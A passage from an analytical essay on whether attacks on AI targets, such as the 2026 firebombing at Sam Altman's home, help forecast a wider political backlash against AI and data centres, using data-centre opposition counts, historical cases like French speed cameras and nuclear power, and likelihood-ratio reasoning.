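Relae, a different firm that counts only cancellations, found 16 between July and September 2026, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally refused seven projects and ended four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae put the value of the 16 at $64 billion. Data Center Watch's first report gave the same total, but it covered two years and consisted mostly of delays.

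Cancellations would probably have risen somewhat anyway, because developers were proposing more data centres. Hispa (2026) counts 819 new projects between January and October 2026, against 764 in the whole of 2025, in *Q4 2026 Data Center Activity Report*, published by LandGate, a company that sells data on sites. The monthly rate of new projects therefore rose by about 29 per cent, while cancellations more than doubled. For every 100 projects that developers announced, opponents or officials stopped about four in the third quarter of 2025 and between six and seven a year later. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from two firms and developers had usually announced the cancelled projects earlier. Still, it suggests that opposition was becoming more effective while construction plans kept growing.

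### Moratoria from Maine to New York

The project counts understate how much state and local governments changed their approach. Maine's legislature passed a pause on new data centres in spring 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to Techstrong IT. Data Center Watch says that Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to impose such a ban. Seattle adopted a one-year pause.

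New York then became the first state with a moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, stopped new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, for a year while the state worked out rules for them. The moratorium was already in force when Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, described a shift towards acting before a developer applies. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered a pause on new connections to the electricity grid and an audit of projects.

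Several local governments restricted data centres after developers approached neighbouring communities. On 16 June, Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre across the state border in Hermantown, Minnesota. In August, Harpersville, Alabama, which had received no proposal itself, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached nearby communities. Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centres until 2031 because of its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed one there.

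Restrictions thus spread from place to place, somewhat as the Swing riots did, but through council votes. Hearing what a neighbouring town is facing is enough to prompt a council to act, so the spread can be explained without the April attacks. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month pause on 30 June in response to the same worries about land and the environment that opponents elsewhere had raised since at least 2025.

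President Trump has called the opposition a "China PR thing". Experts told the fact-checker PolitiFact that this was an exaggeration. A foreign publicity campaign could help spread a petition, but it would have trouble producing hundreds of local groups with complaints about particular sites.

### September: threats and a new alarm

In September 2026 the American broadcaster Scripps News reported that local officials were receiving threats over data centres and that police were arresting residents at public meetings. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) presents both as signs of rising tension, but they are very different as evidence of violence. A threat to a councillor may be a crime and can frighten officials out of public life. The arrest of a resident in Claremore, Oklahoma, that February was for speaking too long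 at a town hall. Including it in a list of anti-AI incidents would mean counting a man who had come to argue with his council in public.

No national count of such threats exists for the months before and after April. The threats may have become more common, or reporters may have paid more attention to them after the Indianapolis shooting. Break-ins also occurred at offices in Montreal that month, but one more incident is too few to tell a new wave from chance.

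Also in September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with such risks, reported that public attention to them surged. That attention concerned the danger of AI itself, whereas most data-centre opponents had complained about bills, water and noise.

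The timing can make the firebombing seem more important than it was. Like the forecast of government action against 5G, an April forecast of rising alarm about AI would have come true for a different reason, in this case an insider's resignation. Moreno-Gama's alleged document and Coxon's warning expressed a similar fear, which people had held for years before either of them acted on it. Pew's June survey was too early to show whether the September alarm changed opinion.

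### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so the result alone is weak evidence of views on AI. The ballot measures on data centres are better evidence of an organised opposition. Seventeen had advanced by late September, on matters such as zoning, noise, energy and water use, and whether voters should approve new projects. Ten others had failed to advance.

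McLaren described the midterms as an election "ruled by data center ballot measures". There is weaker evidence that the issue decided who won office. In September Data Center Watch, which has an incentive to stress the political risk, found only limited evidence that candidates' positions on data centres consistently determined results. After the vote, the news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided races outside some local contests and ballot measures. The Daily Yonder, which covers rural America, found that local data centres had a mixed effect in rural counties.

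Transformer did find other signs of political change, because the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favoured AI safety did well. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would have to sign it. Later that month Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, was among incoming House leaders who urged a national moratorium on new data centres. A moratorium bill would have to pass the new Congress, which first meets in January 2027.

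The evidence of a political backlash is stronger for data centres than for AI itself. Councils had refused permits for data centres, and a state had stopped approving the largest ones, so opponents had already changed official policy. By December 2026, opposition to AI itself had led to warnings, bills and some successful campaign groups, but no national law restricting the technology.

### Did the attacks come first?

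In the United States, Data Center Watch's count of opposition groups rose from 142 to 833 before either of the April attacks. If attacks were an early warning, they should have become more frequent before that growth, but RANE mentions only a few low-level ones, too few to show such a pattern. The growth so far may be only the beginning of the main backlash, but in that case the groups, bills and petitions would already have been a warning of it.

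On the late-symptom view, violence follows a large mobilisation and comes as lawful protest declines. The American attacks did follow a large mobilisation, but the evidence of a decline is mixed. Fewer projects were blocked or delayed in the second quarter than in the first, and the number of groups was almost flat, which fits the view. The signatures, the New York moratorium and the third-quarter cancellations do not fit it, and ballot measures were still multiplying in September, so the movement had not obviously passed its peak. The two American attacks look more like by-products of a growing conflict, which gives more people a reason to be angry and a few of them a local target.

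The early-warning view seems to have stronger support in Europe. Data Center Watch began following opposition there only in 2026, and its lead analyst, Miquel Vila, thinks the United States has generally been ahead of a phenomenon that is becoming global. If large campaigns against data centres now grow in France and Germany, the Meudon arson and the Berlin blackout will have come before them. But that order would be weak evidence, because networks that commit sabotage nearly every year do so whether or not a backlash follows.

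If attacks on AI are unrelated to wider opposition, they should not consistently come before or after it. Two American attacks in one week are too few to test this, but the data are enough to reject the strong claim that the attacks set off the opposition.

People who follow the news could easily have thought that the firebombing came before the surge in opposition groups, because the firebombing was reported at once, in April, while Data Center Watch took months to publish its counts. S&P Global was still quoting the figure of 188 groups in January 2026, by which time there were at least 396. The surge of early 2026 reached the wider press in June, when Fortune reported that the number of groups had grown to 833.

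## How much an attack should change a forecast

Suppose that on 1 April 2026 a forecaster put the chance of a national law restricting AI by the end of 2028 at 20 per cent. Within ten days, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. How much the forecaster should change the estimate depends on how often attacks happen before a backlash, compared with how often they happen when no backlash follows.

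### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of backlash cases in which an attack came first ÷ share of other cases in which an attack happened

If attacks are equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and an attack should not change the forecast. An attack should raise the forecast if the ratio is above 1 and lower it if the ratio is below 1.

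Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20 per cent forecast has odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Then:

later odds = earlier odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, attackers struck five of six technologies before a mass backlash, and four of six that never met one. The shares are 83 and 67 per cent, so the ratio is 1.25. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio raises them from 0.25 to 0.3125, which moves the forecast from 20 to about 24 per cent (odds divided by one plus the odds). A ratio of 10 would have raised the same forecast to 71 per cent.

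In this example, a lack of attacks would change the forecast more than an attack would. One in six backlash technologies escaped attack, compared with two in six of the others. This ratio of 0.5 cuts the forecast from 20 to 11 per cent. An attack is weaker evidence because most disputed technologies get attacked sooner or later.

Reclassifying a single case would also change the result. If one of the five attacks before a backlash turned out to be an accident, like the Waymo that caught fire after driving through a lit firework, both shares would be four in six and the ratio would drop to 1.

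### Nuclear power

A forecaster who wants to replace the invented numbers with real ones needs cases beyond those that attackers made famous. Nuclear power is one, because its opponents built one of the largest movements against any technology, and in Europe the mass protests mostly came before the worst violence. In February 1975 demonstrators occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl, in south-west Germany, and the plant was never built. Tens of thousands of people marched against the Superphénix reactor in south-east France in July 1977, and someone fired rockets at it in January 1982. In the Basque Country, large marches against the Lemoiz plant in 1976 and 1977 came before the separatist group ETA began attacking it in December 1977. ETA murdered the chief engineer in 1981, and the plant never opened.

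That order fits the view that attacks are a late symptom of a backlash, although ETA was fighting the Spanish state for other reasons and would have kept killing people even if nobody had planned a reactor.

One isolated attack did come before a wider backlash, the big American protests against nuclear power in the later 1970s. On 22 February 1974 Sam Lovejoy, an organic farmer, took a crowbar to a weather tower at Montague, Massachusetts, where a power company wanted to build two reactors. He brought down 349 feet of the 550-foot tower, then gave the police a statement taking full responsibility. A court acquitted him on a technicality. Local opinion turned against the plant, and the company cancelled it in 1980, by which time slower growth in demand for electricity was also hurting such projects. But Lovejoy, like the French crop-pullers, hurt nobody and gave his name, so his neighbours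 could admire him more easily than they could a masked arsonist.

### French speed cameras

France began installing automatic speed cameras in 2003, and drivers began damaging them almost at once. According to the official answer to a written question in the National Assembly (Le Fur 2005, *radars*), there were 487 acts of vandalism between June 2004 and May 2005. Most involved spray paint or broken glass, but 33 cameras had to be replaced after being burned or destroyed.

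In November 2018 the Yellow Vest protesters blocked roads across France over a rise in fuel tax. Damage to speed cameras had already risen, as it should have if it is a leading indicator. In January 2018 the government announced that it would cut the speed limit on secondary roads from 90 to 80 km/h from July. De Montgolfier and Gabouty (2019), in *Sécurités*, a Senate budget report, found that damage increased from the announcement onwards, though most of it was light. It grew again when the new limit took effect. BikeSocial's *Speed camera vandalism at new high* (2018), published nearly six weeks before the first big day of protest, counted more than 400 cases in July alone. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, cited local figures that summer, including 19 damaged cameras in the Haute-Loire since early July.

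The size of the early rise is harder to establish. On an anti-camera website, *France, Germany, Italy* quotes official totals of 4,097 attacks in 2017 and 10,317 in 2018. Much of that increase came too late to be a warning, because the peak lasted from November 2018 to March 2019, when vandals destroyed nearly a quarter of all fixed cameras. The 400 cases in July were not far above the 2017 monthly average of about 340, though the two counts may have used different definitions.

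Lawful protest was growing in the same months and was easier to see. In January, 71 per cent of people opposed the lower speed limit, according to *Les « gilets jaunes »* (2018), a note by the French polling company Ifop. One motorcyclists' federation led more than 250 actions before July, and various groups held nearly thirty rallies on a single weekend in April. Ifop calls this campaign a forerunner of the Yellow Vests, because some of the same groups returned in the autumn to fight the fuel tax. *The origins of the gilets jaunes movement* (Boyer, Delemotte and colleagues, 2020) found that the lower limit and long commutes help explain where the movement first took hold. About 300,000 people joined the movement's protests on the roads on 17 November.

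Attacks on the cameras did increase before the wider backlash, but a forecaster who had already counted the motorcyclists' rallies would have learned little more from the broken cameras.

The result was not a backlash against cameras either. Ministers dropped the fuel tax rise, and in December President Macron announced a 10-billion-euro package. The government kept the cameras and replaced the wrecked ones with turrets that are harder to reach. Damage fell sharply after 2019 and was close to its 2016 level by 2022, according to the interior ministry's answer to Lelouis (2023), *Sur l'ampleur de dégradation des radars*.

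### Seventeen cases

The table sorts seventeen cases, each a technology in a particular place. A case counts as a backlash if opponents got a government to restrict or abandon the technology itself. It counts as attacked if anyone sabotaged the technology, or attacked people or buildings connected with it, before the backlash. If there was no backlash, an attack at any time counts. The table omits AI because AI is the case to be forecast.

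| | Backlash against the technology | No such backlash |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked beforehand | GM crops in France; GM crops in Britain | Textile machinery and threshing machines in England; GM crops in the United States; 5G in Britain; office and home computers; driverless cars in Arizona and California; speed cameras in France |
| Not attacked beforehand | GM crops in Austria; nuclear power; linked government files in France; driverless cars in New York; supersonic airliners in the United States | Digital cameras; spreadsheets; satellite navigation |

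The supersonic airliner met a backlash without violence. Campaigners objected to the noise and the cost, Congress stopped paying for Boeing's aircraft in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. The three cases in the last cell met neither attacks nor backlash, though they did harm workers. Digital cameras ruined Kodak, which had once employed well over 100,000 people, and spreadsheets replaced many bookkeeping clerks.

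Attacks came before the backlash in two of the seven backlash cases (29 per cent) and occurred in seven of the ten other cases (70 per cent), which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.41. Taken literally, that ratio means the firebombing should have lowered the forecast chance of a law against AI from 20 per cent to 9 per cent.

Nobody should take that literally, because several codings are open to argument and four could reasonably go the other way. The Yellow Vests were a backlash, even if not one against cameras. Lovejoy toppled the tower before the American anti-nuclear movement grew. The Swing riots helped to bring about the Reform Act, and Congress did pass a law on labelling GM food. Each row below keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

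| Coding | Attacked first, backlash cases | Attacked, other cases | Ratio | A 20% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first sorted | 2 of 7 | 7 of 10 | 0.41 | 9% |
| Yellow Vests count as the backlash | 3 of 8 | 6 of 9 | 0.56 | 12% |
| Lovejoy counts as an early attack | 4 of 8 | 6 of 9 | 0.75 | 16% |
| Reform Act counts as the backlash | 5 of 9 | 5 of 8 | 0.89 | 18% |
| American labelling law counts | 6 of 10 | 4 of 7 | 1.05 | 21% |

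Other changes would lower the ratio. France refused to let farmers grow GM maize four months before anyone destroyed a trial there, so a strict analyst could move France out of the attacked group. Making that change to the first row lowers the ratio to 0.2 and the forecast to 5 per cent. Reasonable people working from the same history could therefore forecast anywhere from 5 to 21 per cent.

Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if every case in the first row were coded correctly and the cases were a random sample, the usual 95 per cent range for the ratio would run from about 0.12 to 1.4, which would put the forecast between 3 and 26 per cent. The true uncertainty is wider because the cases are not independent. France, Britain and Austria went through the same food scare at the same time, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

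### How the count goes wrong

A more basic problem than any single coding decision is that most cases in the table's top right cell are there because somebody attacked the technology. Hardly anyone writes about opponents who petition against a machine and lose, so almost all the failed oppositions on the list are violent ones. This makes attacks look like a sign that opposition will fail, and it is the main reason the ratio came out below 1.

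People who start from successful movements make the opposite mistake. Someone looking for the origins of the American anti-nuclear movement will soon find Lovejoy, a farmer who knocked over a weather tower, because the movement remembered him and a documentary about him came out in 1975. If no movement had followed, few people would know about his attack.

Technologies that met neither attacks nor backlash cause a different problem, because there is no natural limit to how many an analyst can list. The table has three. If it had 30, the share of no-backlash technologies that were attacked would drop to 7 in 37, the ratio would rise to 1.5, and a 20 per cent forecast would rise to 27 per cent. If it had 100, the ratio would be about 4.4 and the forecast would rise to 52 per cent, although the analyst would have learned only that more technologies, such as fax machines and pocket calculators,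 met neither attacks nor backlash.

The mistake there is to keep the 20 per cent as the starting figure. A list with 100 quiet technologies contains seven backlashes in 114 cases, a base rate of about 6 per cent. Updating that base rate by the likelihood ratio of 4.4 gives 22 per cent. The original table, with a base rate of 7 in 17 and a ratio of 0.41, also gives 22 per cent. The number of quiet cases doesn't affect the result, because two of the nine attacked technologies met a backlash however many quiet ones are included. Problems arise only when the starting figure comes from one reference class and the ratio from another.

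Undisputed technologies such as fax machines are the wrong comparison class for AI. AI and data centres were already widely disputed by April 2026, and the starting forecast should reflect that. An attack should then raise the forecast only if attacks are more common among disputed technologies that go on to face a backlash than among those that don't. Even technologies that seem uncontroversial need checking. In the 1970s, for example, American unions and consumer groups responded to barcode scanners by persuading several states to require shops to put a price on every item.

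The figure of two in nine is right only if no attack has been forgotten. Adding the 2011 murder of a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico, which led to no wider revolt, makes it two in ten. There is no full database of anti-technology attacks, so Lubrano suggests recoding existing databases, where analysts have filed many such attacks under headings like "anarchist" or "radical environmentalist". He also notes that low-level sabotage rarely gets much attention when there is bigger news. Including the forgotten attacks would most likely lower the share that were followed by a backlash.

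For now, the number of attacks on record mostly reflects who was counting. Nuclear sites are well covered. Ackerman and Halverson's *NuFAD* is a database of attacks on nuclear facilities from 1961 to 2014, and *50 years of terrorism against the nuclear industry*, by De Cauwer, Barten and colleagues, reviews 91 incidents from a separate global terrorism database covering 1970 to 2020. French drivers damaged more than a hundred times as many speed cameras in 2018 alone. The difference reflects how easy a roadside camera is to reach and what each group of researchers or officials chose to count, so it is useless as a measure of how much people hate either technology.

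Press reports are a poor substitute for official counts of attacks, because the number of stories can rise when editors become more interested, even if attacks don't increase. In October 2018, with the Yellow Vests already organising online, Gouttefarde (2018), in *Dégradations des radars automatiques*, asked the interior minister for monthly figures on damaged speed cameras since January 2017. A forecaster would have wanted those figures that week. The answer came in March 2021 and gave only a four-year total of about 27,800 cases of damage of every kind. Until then, people had to rely on press reports.

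A bad forecast can seem right if the outcome it predicts is vague. Someone who took the 487 speed cameras damaged in 2004 and 2005 as a sign of coming unrest would have seemed right within months, because riots broke out in French suburbs in the autumn of 2005. Those riots followed the deaths of two teenagers and had nothing to do with speed limits. A forecast of "a revolt by motorists" would not have come true until 2018, unless the Breton protests of 2013 against a lorry tax counted as one.

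The same sign has reappeared in France. The Connexion's *Speed radars increasingly vandalised in France* reports that up to 15 per cent of fixed cameras are out of service, many because of deliberate damage, and that every camera in the department of Eure-et-Loir was damaged at least once in 2025. Anyone who reads this as an early warning should set a threshold and a date for it now.

A likelihood ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 seems defensible for an isolated attack on a technology that people are already arguing about. That would move a 20 per cent forecast to between 11 and 27 per cent. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either end of that range, so it is sensible to leave the forecast at about 20 per cent.

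The two American attacks of April 2026 should not change the forecast much more than one attack would. Multiplying by 1.25 twice would give 28 per cent, but that is valid only if the attacks were independent, and both attackers may have been reacting to the same news.

### Forecasting further attacks

An attack is better evidence that another attack will follow than that a wider backlash will. One reason is that attackers who get away can do it again, as the man suspected of egging Waymos in Denver apparently has. Arsonists have set fire to the same two cameras near Meyrargues and Peyrolles-en-Provence several times since February 2026, sometimes within days of a repair, and one camera in Brittany burned three times between 2024 and 2025. Once the only suspect is in custody, as Moreno-Gama is, the attack can lead to another only if someone imitates it.

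Imitation needs very few people, as the British mast fires showed. French officials worried enough about copying to keep quiet about camera damage during the Yellow Vest protests, according to The Local, an English-language news site. Their silence didn't help, and by then vandals had wrecked 250 of the 3,275 fixed cameras beyond repair and put another 1,500 out of action. Some vandals were surely copying damage they had seen from the road, while others were angry about the same things at the same time. The distinction doesn't matter if the only question is whether another camera will be burned.

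Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attacks on AI targets in one country average one a year. The chance of at least one in an ordinary month is about 8 per cent. If an attack triples the rate for the following month, the chance rises to 22 per cent, and the odds more than triple. The same attack might change an election forecast by only a percentage point or two, or not at all.

A forecast of further attacks can also be tested quickly. A backlash can take ten years to arrive, as the French ban on GM maize did, and in that time people can find some event that seems to support almost any forecast. Clusters of attacks tend to fade within months, as the British mast fires and the worst of the French camera-wrecking did. If a month passes without another attack, the forecaster should go back to 8 per cent.

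## Other signs that a mass backlash is coming

An isolated attack should barely change a forecast of a wider backlash, so forecasters need other evidence. Eight signs are worth following, and several organisations publish data on them. The National Conference of State Legislatures tracks state bills, and Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, lists ballot measures. The federal Energy Information Administration reports electricity prices. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. Media Cloud provides a searchable archive of news stories.

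| Sign | Measure | Who publishes it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition groups | Number of groups, and of places that have one | Data Center Watch | Quarterly, two to three months late |
| Refusals and bans | Refused permits, moratoria, ballot results | Data Center Watch, National Conference of State Legislatures, Ballotpedia | Quarterly for permits, otherwise as they happen |
| Salience | Share of people who name AI as the country's most important problem | Gallup | Monthly |
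| Support across parties | Restrictions in states that each party governs | National Conference of State Legislatures | Mostly in spring, when legislatures sit |
| Adoption by established organisations | Votes by unions, churches and farm groups; promises by retailers | Nobody collects them | Irregular, often at yearly conferences |
| Visible local losses | Household electricity prices; job cuts that employers blame on AI | Energy Information Administration; Challenger, Gray & Christmas | Monthly |
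| Closed channels of complaint | Projects that go ahead after a local vote against them | Nobody collects them | Irregular |
| Press coverage | Stories a week about AI or data centres | Media Cloud | Daily |

### Groups, refusals and bans

Growth in opposition groups has been the best recent predictor of a wider backlash. The number of American groups fighting data centres more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. On 14 July, New York became the first state to halt large data centres, S&P Global reported. On 3 November, 41 local measures to restrict them were on ballots in ten states, and only one town voted in the industry's favour, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

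That is one sequence in one country, though, and groups often form because a developer has announced a project, so their number partly reflects how many projects are planned. The count of states with a group also stops being informative once nearly every state has one, as was the case by June. Counting counties with a group would have stayed useful for longer. But it would still give three neighbours with a Facebook page the same weight as an organisation that can fill a school gym, so attendance at hearings is better evidence where someone records it.

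Refused permits and local bans are already a backlash in the places that adopt them. Whether they lead to a wider one depends on who can overrule whom. Each EU government had a vote on GM crops, so early national bans could lead to a wider moratorium, whereas Congress could replace Vermont's GM-labelling law with a weaker one. State restrictions on data centres could spread or be overridden, so a forecaster should also watch for bills in Congress that would override them.

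Counts of restrictions can mislead because some are only symbolic. In August the council of Jefferson, Texas, unanimously passed a resolution against data centres, according to Data Center Watch, but such a resolution doesn't stop anyone from building. Bills are even weaker evidence. By July lawmakers in 14 states besides New York had considered a ban or delay, but six of those bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another.

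The ballot results also exaggerate national feeling, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already strong. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links the November votes to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years. Following those organisers would have given a forecaster more warning than waiting for the votes.

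### How much people care, and in which party

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. Because people have to choose, their answers are a better measure of how much AI matters to them than asking whether they like it. On some measures, opinion of AI is already so low that it can hardly fall far enough to signal a backlash. Only 13 per cent told Gallup in 2024 that AI would do more good than harm, and 12 per cent did in 2025.

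Some forecasters expect the public to see AI as a much more important issue. In August 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, was that 19.3 per cent of Americans would name AI or technology as the top problem in January 2028 (*What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, 2025). Few problems other than the economy, immigration and the government usually get that many mentions.

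There is less reason to think that salience rises before a backlash. People tend to name a problem once it has been in the news, so Gallup's figure will probably rise at the same time as a backlash. The sacrifices people make for a cause may increase earlier, as they did when French motorcyclists held rallies before the Yellow Vest protests. The poll can also miss anger about AI, since a voter furious about a data centre's effect on her electricity bill may well answer "the cost of living".

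Support in both parties matters because a restriction can then survive a change of government, as France's restrictions on GM maize did under conservative and Socialist governments. But when the parties agree, election results may not show how voters feel about the issue. In the 2026 race for governor of Texas, the Democrat, Gina Hinojosa, called for a moratorium on data centres (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Her Republican opponent, Greg Abbott, had ordered a pause on new grid connections. Hinojosa won, but a voter who wanted to punish the industry could have chosen either candidate.

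The Texas results may also be a sign that the issue is becoming partisan. The winning Democrats included the next senator, James Talarico, who wants to end a data-centre tax exemption that could cost the state $3.3 billion. They also included the party's first agriculture commissioner in 40 years, who promises to help communities fight projects. A party that adopts a cause draws more attention to it but may drive away the other party's supporters. The estimated probability of a federal law should fall if Republican legislators begin to drop their bills, even if Democrats file more.

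### Who takes up the cause

Established organisations have members, money and meetings before a dispute starts. Supermarkets and farmers moved early against GM crops in Europe, as the drivers' union did against robotaxis in New York, so an established organisation taking up the cause is probably the best leading indicator on the list. But nobody counts these cases, so a forecaster has to read conference agendas to find them.

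A union leader's speech is much weaker evidence of a backlash than a vote by members, and unions can disagree with each other. Building workers, for example, have reason to welcome data centres because they are paid to build them. The part retailers played in the backlash against GM food has no obvious equivalent for AI, because shoppers cannot check a product for AI as campaigners once tested food for GM soya. The closest equivalent would be a large consumer brand that advertised itself as free of AI and took customers from its rivals.

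In London, groups with different complaints about AI have started to march together. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Maxime Fournes, who runs the campaign group PauseAI, told one crowd that they had come with separate worries about safety, work, art and democracy and had all concluded that AI should slow down. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that the climate group helped to organise a march to Downing Street over AI and data centres on 5 December 2026. Extinction Rebellion can teach newer groups a lot, but it may also be an older movement looking for a new issue. The march drew hundreds of people, which is not many for London.

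Job losses may draw more people into protests against AI than fear of human extinction. In August 2025, users of Manifold, a site for betting play money on future events, could bet on the main theme of the first AI protest of more than 100,000 people in the market *What will the dominant theme(s) of the first AI protest*. The prices, which serve as probabilities, gave job losses 45 per cent and human extinction 5 per cent. Only 15 people had traded, but the estimate is sensible because people who have lost their jobs already have a grievance and often have a union to march with.

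### Losses and ignored complaints

In the English cases, the earliest warning sign was losses that people could see, where the location of threshing machines helped to predict riots two decades later. The modern equivalents are higher electricity bills and layoffs. These are unreliable signs because many people lose their livelihoods to a technology without any backlash, as Kodak's workers did, and employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

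People can oppose data centres without having been harmed by one. Fortune (2026) reported in June that only 8 per cent of Americans who oppose data centres live near one. Whether living nearby makes people more likely to object depends on the share of all Americans who live near one. If that share is 4 per cent, for example, neighbours are twice as common among opponents as in the population. Either way, most of the opposition comes from people who have heard about other people's bills, noise and water. The locations of existing data centres would therefore be a worse guide to where people protest now than the locations of threshing machines were in 1830, when news travelled on foot.

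People have more reason to be angry when their complaints go unanswered. Fortune (2026) reported in May that construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after the town voted against it. Some councils have signed secrecy agreements with developers, which keep residents from learning about a project until late. Complaints have led some states to restrict these agreements.

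Ignored complaints, like the Luddites' petitions, have preceded attacks more reliably than political change. In a democracy, people who lose at one level can try another, so Saline's residents could take their anger to a state election. A forecaster should therefore check what people do after a refusal. Losing is also easy to confuse with being ignored. A council that listens to objectors for six hours and then approves the project has heard them, even if they think poorly of its decision.

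### Press coverage

The sociologist Allan Mazur studied disputes over nuclear power and over adding fluoride to drinking water. In *The Dynamics of Technical Controversy* (1981), he argued that opposition to a technology rises when the press covers the dispute more, even if the articles are balanced, and eases when coverage falls. Readers who see experts argue about safety for months may decide that the technology isn't entirely safe. If Mazur is right, a forecaster can count stories without judging their tone, which is easy to do every day.

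AI as a whole fits the theory badly. Newspapers have covered it heavily since 2023, yet Pew's measure of concern has hardly moved. Data centres fit better, since opposition to them grew in 2026 while views of AI stayed the same. The relevant stories are probably those about the specific thing people could vote against.

The clearest recent sign comes from Britain. In September 2026, newspapers covered AI agents that had hacked companies and a former Anthropic researcher's warning of human extinction. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British branch within days. The firebombing of Altman's home had been world news five months earlier, but the branch's director, Joseph Miller, described steady growth over three years and a sudden change only that September.

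Signing up is easy, and two months later the group's largest rally drew about 1,000 people. If 20,000 people had joined and only new members marched, one in twenty of those who joined came. Forecasters can also count an attack twice by raising a forecast once for the attack and again for the hundreds of news stories it produces.

### Attacks that carry more information

Public sympathy for the attacker is one reason to give an attack more weight, if that sympathy is measured properly. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) found a limited but notable number of supportive messages after the firebombing, far fewer than after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. A poll that asked both whether the attack was acceptable and whether the respondent had ever contacted an official about AI would be much stronger evidence, because sympathisers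 who already go to meetings could add to a political backlash, while those who only post jokes probably won't.

Copycat attacks are stronger evidence of a coming backlash when the imitators have no connection with the first attacker or with one another, because several strangers then share both the grievance and the willingness to act. It is therefore more useful to count separate attackers than incidents. But, as the British mast fires showed, even unconnected copycat attacks are better evidence of future attacks than of how people will vote.

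An attacker's ties to an open organisation are harder to interpret. Before the firebombing, the man accused of it had joined a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development and posted regularly on its chat server, according to the Soufan Center. The group disowned the attack. French crop-pullers, by contrast, acted in their organisation's name, and their attacks were evidence of its strength. Membership alone is weak evidence, and will become weaker as the groups grow. If one American in 100,000 belonged to such a group last year and one in 1,000 does next year, an attacker picked at random would be a hundred times as likely to be a member, even if the groups had done nothing to encourage him. Forecasters can learn more from whether the group's members defend the attack and whether its lawful supporters leave.

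An attack on a local target is also a stronger sign of a coming mass backlash than an attack on a symbol such as Altman. The note left at Ron Gibson's house links that shooting to a dispute with a known electorate and an election date. The Soufan Center expects local elections to become a main battleground for peaceful resistance to AI, and warns that candidates who support data centres may face violence.

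### How well unrest forecasts work

Governments have paid for systems that forecast unrest. The best documented is EMBERS, which researchers at Virginia Tech and other universities built for an American intelligence research agency. From November 2012 it analysed tweets, news, blogs, food prices and exchange rates from ten Latin American countries and sent out about 40 warnings a day. Each warning included a date, a city, the group expected to protest, the reason and a probability (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014, *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*). An independent organisation, MITRE, compared the warnings with protests that newspapers reported.

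EMBERS beat two of the agency's targets and narrowly missed two others. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the system's third year 87 per cent of its warnings matched a real protest, and it had warned of 79 per cent of the protests that occurred. The target for both measures was 80 per cent. Warnings came 9.76 days ahead on average, against a target of seven, and scored 3.4 out of 4 for the accuracy of their details (date, place, group and reason), against a target of 3.5.

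EMBERS's record is less impressive as a guide to backlashes for two reasons. Its lead time is counted to the day a newspaper reported the protest, which can be later than the protest itself. The ten countries also had hundreds of protests a month, so many warnings would have come true by chance or because protests recurred regularly. A simple model that projected past protests forward made about half as many perfect forecasts as EMBERS did in 2013.

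The hardest test came that June, when a rise in Brazilian bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais set off protests that millions of people joined. The 2014 paper credits EMBERS with forecasting the uptick, but the 2016 paper says that it missed the initial uptick and then forecast the growth. About 68 per cent of its warnings in that period came from a program that searched for announcements of protests, such as a call to strike on a named date. On 26 June EMBERS warned of a protest in Fortaleza, where some 5,000 people clashed with police the next day.

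EMBERS was good at detecting protests that people were already organising, but poor at detecting when a small grievance became a large one. A forecaster interested in AI can get much of the same information from campaigners' calendars, which give about ten days' notice of a march but no warning of a change in the law two years away.

ViEWS, a project led by Scandinavian peace researchers, looks further ahead, but it forecasts deaths in armed conflict, not protest. In its latest contest, teams had until the end of June 2024 to predict battle deaths in each country for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The organisers stored the entries until the real numbers came in, as *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) describes, so nobody could adjust a model to fit them.

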